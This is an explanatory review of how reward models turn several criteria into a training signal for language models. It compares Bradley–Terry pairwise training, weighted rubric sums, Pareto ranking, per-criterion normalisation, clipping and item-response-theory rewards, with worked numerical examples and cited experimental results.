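# Pairwise comparison, absolute scores and Pareto ranking in reward models with several criteria

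## How reward models score responses, and why several criteria make it hard

A reward model rates a language model's responses during training, so that training can make good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. Developers can check a program with tests and a sum against a known result, but they need a reward model for tasks with no answer key, such as giving medical advice. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) date the use of reward models in training language models to around 2022, when developers trained reward models on human judgements of pairs of responses and used their scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

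Giving each response a single score makes sense when there is only one quality to measure. But medical advice can be accurate but badly written, or clear but unsourced, and researchers disagree about how to turn these mixed qualities into a signal that a training algorithm can use.

### From a score to a change in the policy

The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action. For a language model, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible token after the prompt and the text so far. Xiao and Zhu (2026) describe the usual design of a reward model in *Foundations of Large Language Models*. A pre-trained language model processes the prompt and the finished response, and a learned linear layer turns its internal vector at the last position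 into a single number. That number rates the whole response, so the policy gets no separate score for each sentence.

Training then repeats a loop in which the policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Raw scores are a poor basis for this update because their scale can be lopsided. Xiao and Zhu, for example, imagine a reward model that gives 2 to good actions and −50 to poor ones. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward. The result, called the advantage, is a signed number that determines how strongly the update favours or disfavours a response. In older methods, an extra network estimates the baseline by predicting the expected reward.

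Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the work discussed below, takes its baseline from the responses themselves. The policy samples a group of G responses to one prompt, and the advantage of response i, as Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, write it, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the reward of response i and std is the standard deviation. Take eight responses with rewards 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation 2, so the response with 9 gets an advantage of +2, a response with 5 gets 0, and the response with 2 gets −1.5. In the version of GRPO that *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) sets out, the update multiplies each advantage by the ratio between the new and the old probability of the response. It clips that ratio to keep any one step small, and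 a penalty holds the policy near a reference model.

The reward can come from a checklist instead of one overall impression. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a rubric as a list of weighted criteria for a prompt. A judge, also a language model, takes the prompt, one response and one criterion, and rates whether the response meets the criterion, either with a yes or no or with a probability. The reward is the weighted sum of these outputs. Xie and colleagues built two data sets. In one, every prompt has six criteria, two for hard constraints and four for softer qualities. In the other, which covers science questions, each rubric has between 6 and 11 criteria. People write some rubrics and language models write others. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a model receives seven answers ranked from best to worst and is prompted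 to infer three to five criteria that explain the order, each with an importance weight from 1 to 5.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Many reward models learn from comparisons. Xiao and Zhu list three ways to collect human feedback (choosing the better of two outputs, rating each output on a scale, and ordering a whole list) and describe the first as one of the simplest and most common. It is also easier for raters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can still confidently pick the better of two.

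To get from choices to numbers, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The reward model trains on pairs in which someone has marked a winner, and training lowers the loss −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), where r is the score. The loss is 0.31 if the winner leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1, and the pair with the larger loss has more effect on the model's parameters.

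The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so it doesn't fix their absolute level. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every probability and loss unchanged. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that this holds for any constant shared by all responses to one prompt, but not for a loss that fits ratings directly. A score of 7 from a Bradley–Terry reward model therefore means only that the response ranks above one that scored 6 on the same prompt.

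*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, verdicts on different pairs are independent, only the difference in reward matters, and a single number determines what people prefer. The guide also acknowledges that real preferences often violate these assumptions. With several criteria, the single-number assumption is the least likely to hold.

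### Four meanings of "pairwise"

A Bradley–Terry reward model learns from pairs of responses but, as Xiao and Zhu note, scores each response alone when it is used. It can do this because it assumes that a preference depends on the quality of each candidate and not on any interaction between the two. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on reward models for image generators, states this assumption explicitly. Papers use "pairwise" to describe at least four parts of the process, so whether such a model is pairwise depends on which part is meant.

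The distinction between pairwise comparison and absolute scores can apply to the labels. An annotator who picks the better of two replies supplies a pairwise label. An annotator who gives a reply four stars supplies an absolute score, which papers usually call "pointwise".

"Pairwise" can describe the loss, which need not match the labels. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study developers who have ratings but train on the differences between them. Suppose two responses have ratings of 8 and 6, and the reward model predicts 5 and 3. A pointwise squared loss is 9 for each response, because each prediction is 3 too low. A squared loss on differences is 0, because the predicted gap and the true gap are both 2. Lee and colleagues cite one project that made preference pairs from GPT-4's numerical ratings, and another that made them from value estimates produced by a search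 over reasoning steps. In these examples they regard pairing as an "algorithmic choice" and not as a property of the feedback.

"Pairwise" can also describe what the judge reads when it scores. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that uses two kinds of reward model. Both start from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and train on preference pairs. The single-reply model reads a conversation and one reply and outputs a score. The two-reply model reads the conversation and both replies and outputs which is better, so it can't score a reply by itself. Yang and colleagues give their judge a whole group of candidate translations at once.

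GRPO requires one number per response, so a method that judges pairs must first convert its verdicts. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) rewards each response with its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins within its group. The policy update can also be pairwise, using the comparisons directly. In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) run a set of tests on each program separately, derive statements of the form "this program is better than that one", and raise the probability that the policy's own scores agree with those statements. They never combine the test results into a single reward.

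The four meanings come apart in practice, as the following systems show.

| System | Labels | Training of the reward model | Judge's input | Policy update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, single-reply model | choices between two replies | Bradley–Terry loss on pairs | one reply | uses a score per reply |
| Nie and colleagues, two-reply model | choices between two replies | loss on which reply wins | two replies | none (evaluation only) |
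| Xie and colleagues, small trained judge | yes or no from GPT-4o on each criterion | loss on each label separately | one response, one criterion | GRPO on a score per response |
| Yang and colleagues | annotations by Gemini 2.5 Pro on groups of two to four translations | imitation, then a reward for ordering pairs correctly | the whole group | GRPO on a score per translation |
| Yamashita and colleagues | pass or fail on each test | no reward model to train | one program (tests, no judge) | uses comparisons between programs |

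Much of the apparent disagreement over pairwise methods arises because papers classify them by different properties. Lee and colleagues sort methods by their loss, so they count Bradley–Terry training as pairwise. Liu and colleagues sort reward models by output, so they call a model pointwise if it gives each response its own score, whatever loss trained it. Yang and colleagues likewise count the Bradley–Terry model they trained for comparison as pointwise. These papers use different labels but do not disagree about how the models work. Evidence for pairwise losses therefore does little to show whether a judge should read two responses at once, and a finding that judges rank better with several responses in view is not evidence against collecting labels in pairs.

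### A criterion that does not apply, and criteria with no common unit

So far each response has had one score, or several marks that can easily be combined into one score. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets. The policy samples three responses, and a judge marks each out of 10 for accuracy, clarity and citation quality. The marks in this example are invented.

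| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Citation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 9 | not applicable (cites nothing) |
| C | 7 | 5 | 3 |

One difficulty is that a criterion may not apply to every response. The table has no citation score for B because B has no citations to judge. C's score of 3, by contrast, means that C has citations but they are weak. Many scoring schemes cannot record this difference. Xie and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4o answer yes or no for every combination of response and criterion, so it could not mark a criterion as inapplicable. A designer who wants one reward per response must still decide how to handle the gap, and that choice changes the reward.

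The other difficulty would remain even if the table were full. All the marks are out of 10, but a point of accuracy and a point of clarity measure different things, and the scale does not specify how many points of one make up for losing a point of the other. Criteria are commensurable if their gains and losses can be measured in a common unit. A weighted sum imposes such a unit. With a weight of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.25 on clarity, two points of clarity make up for one point of accuracy, whether or not anyone would accept that trade-off in a question about medicines. Yamashita and colleagues raise this objection to weighted sums in general, noting that the designer can set priorities but must also state how a gain on one requirement compensates for a loss on another. Counting the checks that a response passes has the same problem, because it gives every check the same weight.

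A judge who picks the better of two responses overall still has to weigh clarity against accuracy. The judge does this implicitly, and as Xie and colleagues observe, we can't tell from a single verdict which aspects of a response were right or wrong.

### Pareto dominance, and four positions

Some comparisons require no exchange rate at all. If one response is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on at least one, it is better on any weighting that gives each criterion some positive weight. This relation is Pareto dominance. Writing c_ik for the score of response i on criterion k,

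i dominates j if c_ik ≥ c_jk for every k, and c_ik > c_jk for at least one k.

Without an assumed trade-off between criteria, two responses are incomparable when each is better than the other on some criterion. Yamashita and colleagues illustrate dominance and incomparability with three programs and three tests, writing 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The first program scores (1, 1, 0), the second (0, 0, 1) and the third (1, 0, 0). The first dominates the third because it passes every test the third passes, plus one more. The second is incomparable with each of the others because it is the only program that passes the third test and the only one that fails the first.

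Incomparable responses can't be treated as equally good. In the example, if the second program tied with both the first and the third, the first and third would also have to tie, which would contradict the only improvement that the tests established. Dominance is a strict partial order. No response dominates itself, and if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C, but some pairs have no order. The same definition works for passes and fails and for marks out of 10, provided that every response has a mark on every criterion.

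Researchers have proposed four ways to score responses on several criteria. The most common is to score each response on each criterion and take a weighted sum, as Xie and colleagues do. The second is to have a judge choose the better of two responses, and one of the methods that *RankBuffer* compares does this for every pair in the group. The third is to rank by Pareto dominance alone, as Yamashita and colleagues do, and leave incomparable responses unordered. The fourth is to rank the responses on each criterion separately and then merge the rankings. A method named RLVR² does roughly this. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), it turns scores into wins, ties and losses, fits a Bradley–Terry model for each criterion and averages the results.

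## The case for scoring each response on each criterion

Scoring each response on each criterion keeps detail that a pairwise verdict loses. A developer can't recover the label on each criterion from a pairwise verdict, as Xie and colleagues point out, but can derive a pairwise preference from the labels. If a judge has applied the same rubric to two responses, the developer can add up the points for each and prefer the one with more. That preference reflects only the rubric and its weights, so it can miss a difference that someone reading both responses might notice.

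Scale AI, which sells this kind of training to businesses, also argues that its customers can trace a reward back to criteria that people can read, which they can't do with a label such as "A is better than B".

Supporters also argue that scoring each response takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair. Scoring takes 8 judgements for 8 responses and 16 for 16, while comparing every pair takes 28 and 120. The number of scoring calls grows linearly with the number of responses, but Xie and colleagues have the judge read one criterion at a time, which multiplies that number by the number of criteria. With six criteria, scoring 8 responses takes 48 calls, more than the 28 comparisons. At 13 responses the two methods need the same number of calls, and scoring needs fewer only beyond that.

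Xie and colleagues greatly reduce the computation each call needs. They freeze a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and train a small linear classifier on its last internal vector to predict GPT-4o's yes or no on each criterion. The GPT-4o labels for the classifier used in training cost about $2.43. In matched GRPO runs, judging took 2.33 hours with this judge and 24.98 hours with an 8-billion-parameter judge that generated its verdicts as text. The smaller judge also produced the better policy, which scored 0.643 on the science rubrics, compared with 0.594 for the other trained policy and 0.232 for the untrained one.

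PointRubric is a data set of six-criterion rubrics used to measure how well small judges work. It has 1,042 questions with four responses each: one that meets every criterion, one that fails most of them, one written to comply in part, and one from a model that never saw the rubric. The two hard criteria are worth 3 points each and the four soft ones 1 point each, so a perfect response gets 10. A human annotator relabelled 600 of the 25,008 labels without seeing GPT-4o's answers. The annotator and GPT-4o agreed on 90.9% by weight, and on the better response in 48 of 50 pairs. Most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as clarity and completeness.

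The small judge's total scores also agreed with GPT-4o's preference in 92% of the PointRubric pairs that GPT-4o did not rate as tied. Rubric-RM, a reward model that compares two responses under a rubric, reached at most 58%, even when Xie and colleagues left out the outputs they couldn't parse. This is weak evidence against pairwise judging, because GPT-4o's labels were used both to train the small judge and to determine which response counted as better.

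### Judge, map, weight, add

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the usual procedure for turning criterion labels into a reward. For each prompt, a language model looks at a reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 items, tagging each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge marks every item yes or no, and a yes becomes 1 and a no becomes 0. The tags become weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall. Pitfalls have positive wording ("the response avoids misinformation"), so a response earns the points by avoiding the mistake. The reward is

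r = (w_1 c_1 + … + w_K c_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K)

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and c_k is the 1 or 0. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards between 0 and 1, whether the rubric has seven items or twenty.

Weights let a designer make factual correctness count for more than style, which Gunjal and colleagues consider necessary. But with these weights, missing an essential item lowers the score no more than missing one important and one optional item. A response can therefore miss a critical criterion and make up the loss on easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation and identifies it as a weakness of the standard sum.

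Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the response and the whole rubric, tags included, and give a single rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up scores for each criterion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model each way, and this holistic version did best overall. Compared with training on ratings given without a rubric, it improved scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by up to 7% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. They concluded that fixed weighted sums give more control but "can be brittle".

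This supports using written criteria. It also supports scoring each response alone, because the holistic judge never sees a second response. It fits less well with the argument about traceability, because when the judge weighs the criteria itself, a developer can read the rubric and the rating but can't derive the rating from the rubric. In the same post, Scale AI praises rewards that people can trace to explicit criteria and reports that holistic judging works better than adding points.

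### The sum depends on the units

When every verdict is a 1 or a 0, the weights carry the whole exchange rate between criteria. With graded marks, the size of each scale matters too. Take the three answers about ibuprofen again and leave out citation quality, where B has no mark. Accuracy and clarity alone give these totals:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Sum | Sum with accuracy × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
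| A | 8 | 6 | 14 | 46 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 16 | 44 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 12 | 40 |

B wins on the plain sum, but A would win with the same answers if the designer had marked accuracy out of 50. A leads B by one point of accuracy and trails by three points of clarity, so A comes first whenever a point of accuracy is worth more than three of clarity. C stays last for any positive multipliers because A and B both dominate it on these two criteria, so only the order of A and B depends on the units.

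GRPO's normalisation doesn't solve this, because it happens after the criterion scores are added. With unweighted sums, the advantages are 0 for A and +1.22 for B. Multiplying accuracy by 5 changes them to +1.07 for A and +0.27 for B.

Units also affect the size of the update. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, and the component with the widest spread contributes most to it. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example in which one of several rewards has a variance of 14.17 and the total has a variance of 15.55, so that reward accounts for about 91% of the total's variance. The paper proposes a denominator based on correlations, which don't depend on scale. But every response in a group has the same denominator, so changing it can't alter which response comes first, and A and B would still swap places.

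### Equal weights with unequal influence

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, by Fan and colleagues, shows that some criteria still influence a plain average more than others, even when one judge scores every criterion in the same way. The judge answers yes or no for one response and one criterion, and its score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". A score of 0 means that both answers are equally likely, and a large positive score means that "Yes" is much more likely.

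Judges are more decisive about some criteria than others. A judge may be nearly certain whether a letter includes a date and much less certain whether it is persuasive. Fan and colleagues measure this with the reward gain of a criterion, which is the average score of the responses that satisfy it minus the average score of those that don't. Every score then splits into three parts:

D_ik = a_k + Δ_k Y_ik + ε_ik

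The score of response i on criterion k can be written as D_ik = a_k + Δ_k Y_ik + ε_ik, where a_k is the average score of responses that fail the criterion, Y_ik is 1 if the response truly satisfies it and 0 if not, Δ_k is the reward gain (the average increase in score from satisfying the criterion), and ε_ik is the remainder. In a plain average over K criteria, satisfying criterion k adds Δ_k/K to the expected reward, so a criterion with twice the gain has twice the influence. With Mistral-7B judging PointRubric, the gains averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

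Suppose response i satisfies more criteria than response j. Substituting the formula into the difference between their rewards gives

R_i − R_j = B + G + E

B is the base signal, the lead i would have over j if every criterion had the average gain. It equals the average gain times the difference in the number of criteria they satisfy, divided by K. G is the gain imbalance, which is positive if the criteria that only i satisfies have larger gains than average and negative if the criteria that only j satisfies do. E contains the remaining terms.

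An invented example with three criteria shows how G can reverse the order of two responses. Let the gains be 6, 6 and 24, with an average of 12, and ignore the leftovers. Response i satisfies the first two criteria and j only the third. The base signal is 12 × (2 − 1)/3 = 4 in favour of i. The imbalance is [(6 − 12) + (6 − 12) − (24 − 12)]/3 = −8. The difference is therefore 4 − 8 = −4, so j wins even though it satisfies fewer criteria than i.

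Giving every criterion the same gain, the obvious fix, made raw scores worse at ordering responses when Fan and colleagues tried it. Using the true labels, they subtracted a_k from each score and divided by Δ_k, so that failing responses average 0 and satisfying ones average 1. They then measured how often the rewards put a whole group of responses in the correct order. On PointRubric with Mistral-7B, the share fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. With raw scores, it fell in all four combinations of judge and data set they tried, in one of them by 15 points.

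Dividing by the gain also divides the leftover term. A leftover of 1 becomes 0.05 on a criterion with a gain of 20, but 0.5 on one with a gain of 2. Equalising the gains therefore removes G but enlarges E on the criteria where the judge was least sure. The imbalance in gains also isn't always harmful. The raw scores ordered 99.00% of pairs correctly when G was positive and 86.44% when it was negative.

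### Limiting each criterion's influence

Fan and colleagues' method leaves the gains unequal but caps how much any one score can affect the reward. For each prompt, it sorts the judge's scores across all responses and criteria, then splits them into a low and a high cluster so that scores are as close as possible to the median of their own cluster. The two medians become a floor and a ceiling, and any score outside them moves to the nearer limit. The reward is the ordinary average of the resulting scores, so no single criterion can shift the difference between two responses' rewards by more than the distance from floor to ceiling, divided by K.

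One PointRubric group shows why the floor can matter. A response that satisfied three of the six criteria should have beaten one that satisfied only one. Both failed another criterion, on which the judge gave the better response −6.25 and the worse one −4.125. With only a ceiling, that gap put the worse response ahead. A floor of −3.75 made the two scores on that criterion equal and restored the correct order.

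Fan and colleagues compared five ways of treating the same scores before averaging. The table gives the percentage of groups in which all responses were ranked in the correct order. PointRubric has four responses per group here, and RubricHub-6, which they built from an existing collection, has six responses and 16 criteria.

| Treatment of scores | PointRubric, Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6, Mistral-7B | PointRubric, Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6, Qwen3.6-27B |
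|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw score | 75.30 | 14.87 | 84.89 | 36.99 |
| 1 for yes, 0 for no | 31.41 | 2.30 | 62.83 | 17.17 |
| probability of yes | 74.58 | 13.45 | 85.13 | 36.11 |
| RLVR² (merged rankings) | 65.95 | 13.81 | 84.65 | 38.76 |
| clipping | 77.22 | 16.11 | 85.37 | 42.12 |

Clipping is best in every column, but the margins vary a lot. Its lead over the next method on PointRubric with the Qwen judge is 0.24 points, which is one group out of 417. A simpler version with only a ceiling got 1,004 groups right across all the tests, compared with 1,007 for clipping. Rounding to 1 and 0, the mapping that Gunjal and colleagues used, has the largest effect in the table. It lowers accuracy because it produces many ties, and a tie counts as a mistake when one response should rank higher. Replacing Mistral-7B with the larger Qwen judge improved accuracy more than any change of formula except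 dropping the rounding.

These accuracy figures depend on how Fan and colleagues define the correct order. They rank responses by the number of criteria satisfied, which assumes that all criteria matter equally. Under PointRubric's own weights, a response that meets only the two hard criteria earns 6 points and one that meets only the four soft criteria earns 4, but a count ranks the second response higher. If the judge is more decisive about hard criteria, that imbalance may bring the reward closer to what the rubric's designer wanted, yet it would still count as an error in this test. The results therefore show how faithfully each method recovers a count from noisy scores, but not whether a count is the right target.

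In a further test, Fan and colleagues did use the official weights, 3 for hard and 1 for soft, both to define the correct order and to weight the judge's scores. Even so, accuracy was lower than with equal weights in four of ten settings and unchanged in two. This can happen because a criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain, and the designer controls only the weight. Learned weights did better than equal ones in nine of the ten settings, but they require labelled examples.

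The training experiment gives evidence that doesn't depend on counting the same criteria. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts and tested it on WritingBench, where a separate critic model scores each response from 10 to 100 on five criteria. The untrained model scored 43.32. Averaged over three runs each, training on raw scores raised this to 45.83, training on probabilities to 48.53 and training on clipped scores to 52.24. The gaps are much larger than the variation between runs, which was under half a point. But the experiment covers only one small policy and leaves out the yes-or-no mapping and RLVR².

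### Normalising each criterion before adding

Another repair is to normalise each reward before adding them together. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation separately for each reward, then adds the results. It then rescales the totals over the whole training batch so that advantages don't grow as the designer adds more rewards. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had earlier proposed normalising several objectives to keep one from dominating because of its scale.

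Liu and colleagues start from the observation that GRPO loses information by adding rewards together before normalising them. Suppose two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response fails both and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 (using the standard deviation that divides by n − 1). If the other response passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same. Normalising each reward before adding them gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, so a response that passes both rewards is reinforced more strongly.

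It also removes the dependence on units. In the ibuprofen example, the normalised marks add up to 1.02 for A, 0.67 for B and −1.69 for C, and multiplying accuracy by 5 changes none of them. The relative weight of the criteria now depends on how much the marks vary within the group. Accuracy hardly varies among the three answers, so one point of it is worth about 3.6 points of clarity, and A wins. Suppose the policy samples a fourth answer with 2 for accuracy and 6 for clarity. Nobody would choose this answer, but it widens the spread in accuracy so much that a point of accuracy is worth only 0.64 points of clarity. This reverses the order of the two good answers, and B now beats A by 2.09 to 0.52.

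The method assumes that one standard deviation within the group is worth the same on every criterion, before the designer applies any weights. This is convenient, but it is unrelated to how much a point of accuracy matters to someone taking blood-pressure tablets. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) also standardizes each reward, but uses a fixed mean and standard deviation, calculated from many responses sampled before training, so that 0-or-1 rubric verdicts can be added to the continuous output of a reward model. With these fixed values, the fourth answer could not reverse the order of A and B. The value of one criterion relative to another would still depend on how much the starting model's responses happened to vary.

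Normalising first helped more often than not in experiments. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools. Over five runs, it averaged 32.8% accuracy with normalisation first and 30.2% with GRPO, and used the correct format in 80.7% of cases against 76.3%. The results were more mixed in mathematics, where one reward was for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. A small DeepSeek model scored 29.4% on the AIME competition problems, well above the 23.1% with GRPO but no better than its 29.8% before training. Training did cut the share of its responses over the limit from 91.5% to 6.5%. For Qwen3-4B, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five benchmarks and tied on a third.

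Programs computed all these rewards by checking a format, a length or an answer, so the rewards contained no noise from a judge. With rubric scores from a language model, dividing by a small spread could amplify noise, much as dividing by a small gain did for Fan and colleagues. *GDPO* doesn't test this.

Weights can fail even after normalisation. Keeping to the length limit was much easier than getting the answer right, and the policy learned it first whatever the method. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many responses ran over the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of responses over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The rule replaces simple addition of the two rewards, which let a wrong answer earn reward for being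 short.

Lan (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, sorts medical criteria into five classes, such as accuracy and communication quality, and trains on one class at a time instead of adding scores across classes. On HealthBench this beat the usual weighted sum for four sizes of Qwen3 model, by 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lan attributes the gains to variance, because averaging several classes shrinks the differences between responses. That can't be the full explanation under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so enlarges the differences again. Lan also finds that the order of the classes affects the final result, so the schedule partly sets the exchange rate between classes, as the weights did before.

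### Treating verdicts as evidence of one quality

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) presents Rubric Response Theory, which borrows a model from educational testing. Examiners use the model to estimate a student's ability from which questions the student got right. Rubric Response Theory treats the response as the student and the criteria as the questions. The reward is the estimated ability, which the paper calls quality, rather than a total to which each criterion contributes an amount.

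Each criterion has two parameters. Its difficulty b is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing, and its discrimination a measures how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. The model is

P(response i passes criterion k) = Φ(a_k (z_i − b_k))

where z_i is the hidden quality of response i and Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and it keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy changes. The method starts from a bell-shaped prior over z, combines it with all the verdicts on a response, and takes the most probable z as the reward.

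Two responses with equal points can then get different rewards. Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1, and the prior variance is 1. A response that passes the two easier criteria gets an estimated quality of 0.34, and one that passes the two harder ones gets 0.25. The second estimate is lower because that response failed the easiest criterion, which a response of its apparent quality would usually pass. Passing an additional criterion always raises the estimate.

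This removes the need to choose an exchange rate, because the method never trades one verdict off against another. But it does assume that a common scale underlies the criteria. Yazdani and colleagues state the conditions: all criteria must reflect one shared quality, a better response must be more likely to pass each of them, and once the quality is known, the verdicts must be independent of one another. They tested the last condition and found that the fitted quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts. The remaining dependence was concentrated among criteria with similar wording.

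With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy and GPT-5.5 as the judge, the method satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria than GRPO on the weighted sum, averaged over four data sets. The advantage doesn't clearly carry over to other models, since it was 0.1 points for a Llama model and −0.2 for a smaller Qwen, with a single training run in each condition. The more striking result is that the method needs less judging, because the model estimates in advance how informative each criterion will be for the current responses and can skip the uninformative ones. With half the criteria judged, the policy came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging, which partly addresses the objection that longer rubrics require proportionally more judging.

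It is plausible to assume a single quality for a science question on which a strong response tends to get most things right. The assumption is much less plausible when doing better on one criterion makes another harder to satisfy, as when a response must list every drug interaction but also be short. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that a model with several hidden qualities could handle rubrics with explicit trade-offs. A designer who used one would again have to decide how to combine several numbers for each response.

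## The case for comparing two responses at a time

All of these methods require a judge to score one response at a time on a consistent scale. Supporters of pairwise comparison think that people and language models are bad at this and much better at choosing the better of two responses. Reading two responses together can also expose omissions. For example, a judge may notice that one response lacks a warning because the other includes it.

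*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A Bradley–Terry reward model has to learn what a score of 2 means for both a poem and a bug fix. If the meanings differ, the size of a reward can mislead training. A model that only picks the better of two responses needs no common scale, and Xu and colleagues expect it to work better on unfamiliar prompts for the same reason.

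The effect of a score shift shared by every response to a prompt depends on the training algorithm. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so the shift disappears before the update. Xu and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm in which an extra network has to predict such shifts.

### Why a rater's leniency cancels

Suppose a rater scores two responses to one prompt 3 and 5 and then, in a more generous mood, scores two responses to another prompt 7 and 9. A reward model trained on the raw scores has to fit the 4-point difference between the pairs, even though that difference may not reflect anything in the responses. Training on the difference within each pair avoids this problem, because the gap is 2 both times.

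Subtracting one score from the other corrects only for a rater who marks every response higher or lower by the same amount. If the generous rater also uses a narrower range of marks, giving 8 and 9, the gap shrinks to 1 and no longer matches the first gap. Subtraction also discards real information when the second pair of responses deserved the higher marks. That loss is usually tolerable in training, because the policy has to learn which response to a given prompt is better and never has to choose between responses to different prompts.

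Experiments have disagreed on whether fitting differences helps when numerical ratings are available. Lee and colleagues cite gains from pairwise losses in mathematical reasoning and in ranking speech quality, but also a 2017 study of Atari games in which neither approach consistently led to better play. To find out when pairing helps, they compare two ways of fitting a reward model f to the same ratings. Value regression minimises the average of

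(f(x, a) − r_a)²

where r_a is the rating of response a to prompt x. Value-difference regression takes two responses a and b to the same prompt and minimises the average of

[(f(x, a) − f(x, b)) − (r_a − r_b)]²

Using every pair need not take more computation, because the average loss over all pairs for a prompt is proportional to the variance of the prediction errors for that prompt.

Lee and colleagues assume that the true reward has two parts:

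r*(x, a) = f*(x, a) + b*(x)

The reward model can represent f*, the part of the reward that depends on the response. The other part, b*, depends only on the prompt and can take any form. The paper calls b* a nuisance, and an example would be a rater's leniency towards a particular prompt. Because b* adds the same amount to every response to a prompt, it doesn't change their ranking. The paper leaves open whether rewards for language models really split this way.

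### The bounds for finite and linear models

Suppose first that the learner picks f from a finite list of M candidates, one of which is f*. The data contain N_x prompts with the same number of rated responses each, N in total. Lee and colleagues bound the squared error in how far each response stands above or below its prompt's average, since this is what determines the choice between responses. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constant factors, the bounds are

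value regression: 2ε + [(F² + F·R)/N_x + σ²/N] · log(M/δ)

value-difference regression: [F²/N_x + (σ² + F·R)/N] · log(M/δ)

F is the largest value that any candidate can predict, R is the largest possible rating, and σ² is the variance of the rating noise. The misspecification ε is the mean squared error of the best candidate when it predicts the whole reward, including the nuisance. If no candidate can reproduce the rater's moods, ε stays above zero no matter how much data the developer collects. Value-difference regression has no such term, because the nuisance cancels in every pair.

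Value-difference regression also shrinks the term F·R faster. With 200 prompts and 8 responses to each, it divides the term by 1,600, while value regression divides it by 200. This matters most when ratings vary far more between prompts than between responses to one prompt, because R is then much larger than F.

An upper bound can't prove that a method performs badly, so Lee and colleagues also construct an example where value regression performs badly. They measure regret, the average true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest predicted score instead of the best one. In this example, value regression has positive regret with high probability, while value-difference regression has zero regret with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of prompts grows.

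The result changes for linear models, which score a response by a weighted sum of features. Value-difference regression still removes the bias from the nuisance, but it can have higher variance because it uses only the features on which two responses differ.

Suppose a model has one feature, which equals 1 for ordinary responses and 2 for a rare kind that makes up 1% of the sample. The reward is an unknown weight times this feature, with no nuisance. The rating of any single response then gives an estimate of the weight, whereas a pair gives one only if it contains one response of each kind, which happens in about 2% of pairs. The error bounds include a multiplier that reflects this geometry, and it is about 3.9 for value regression and 50.5 for value-difference regression.

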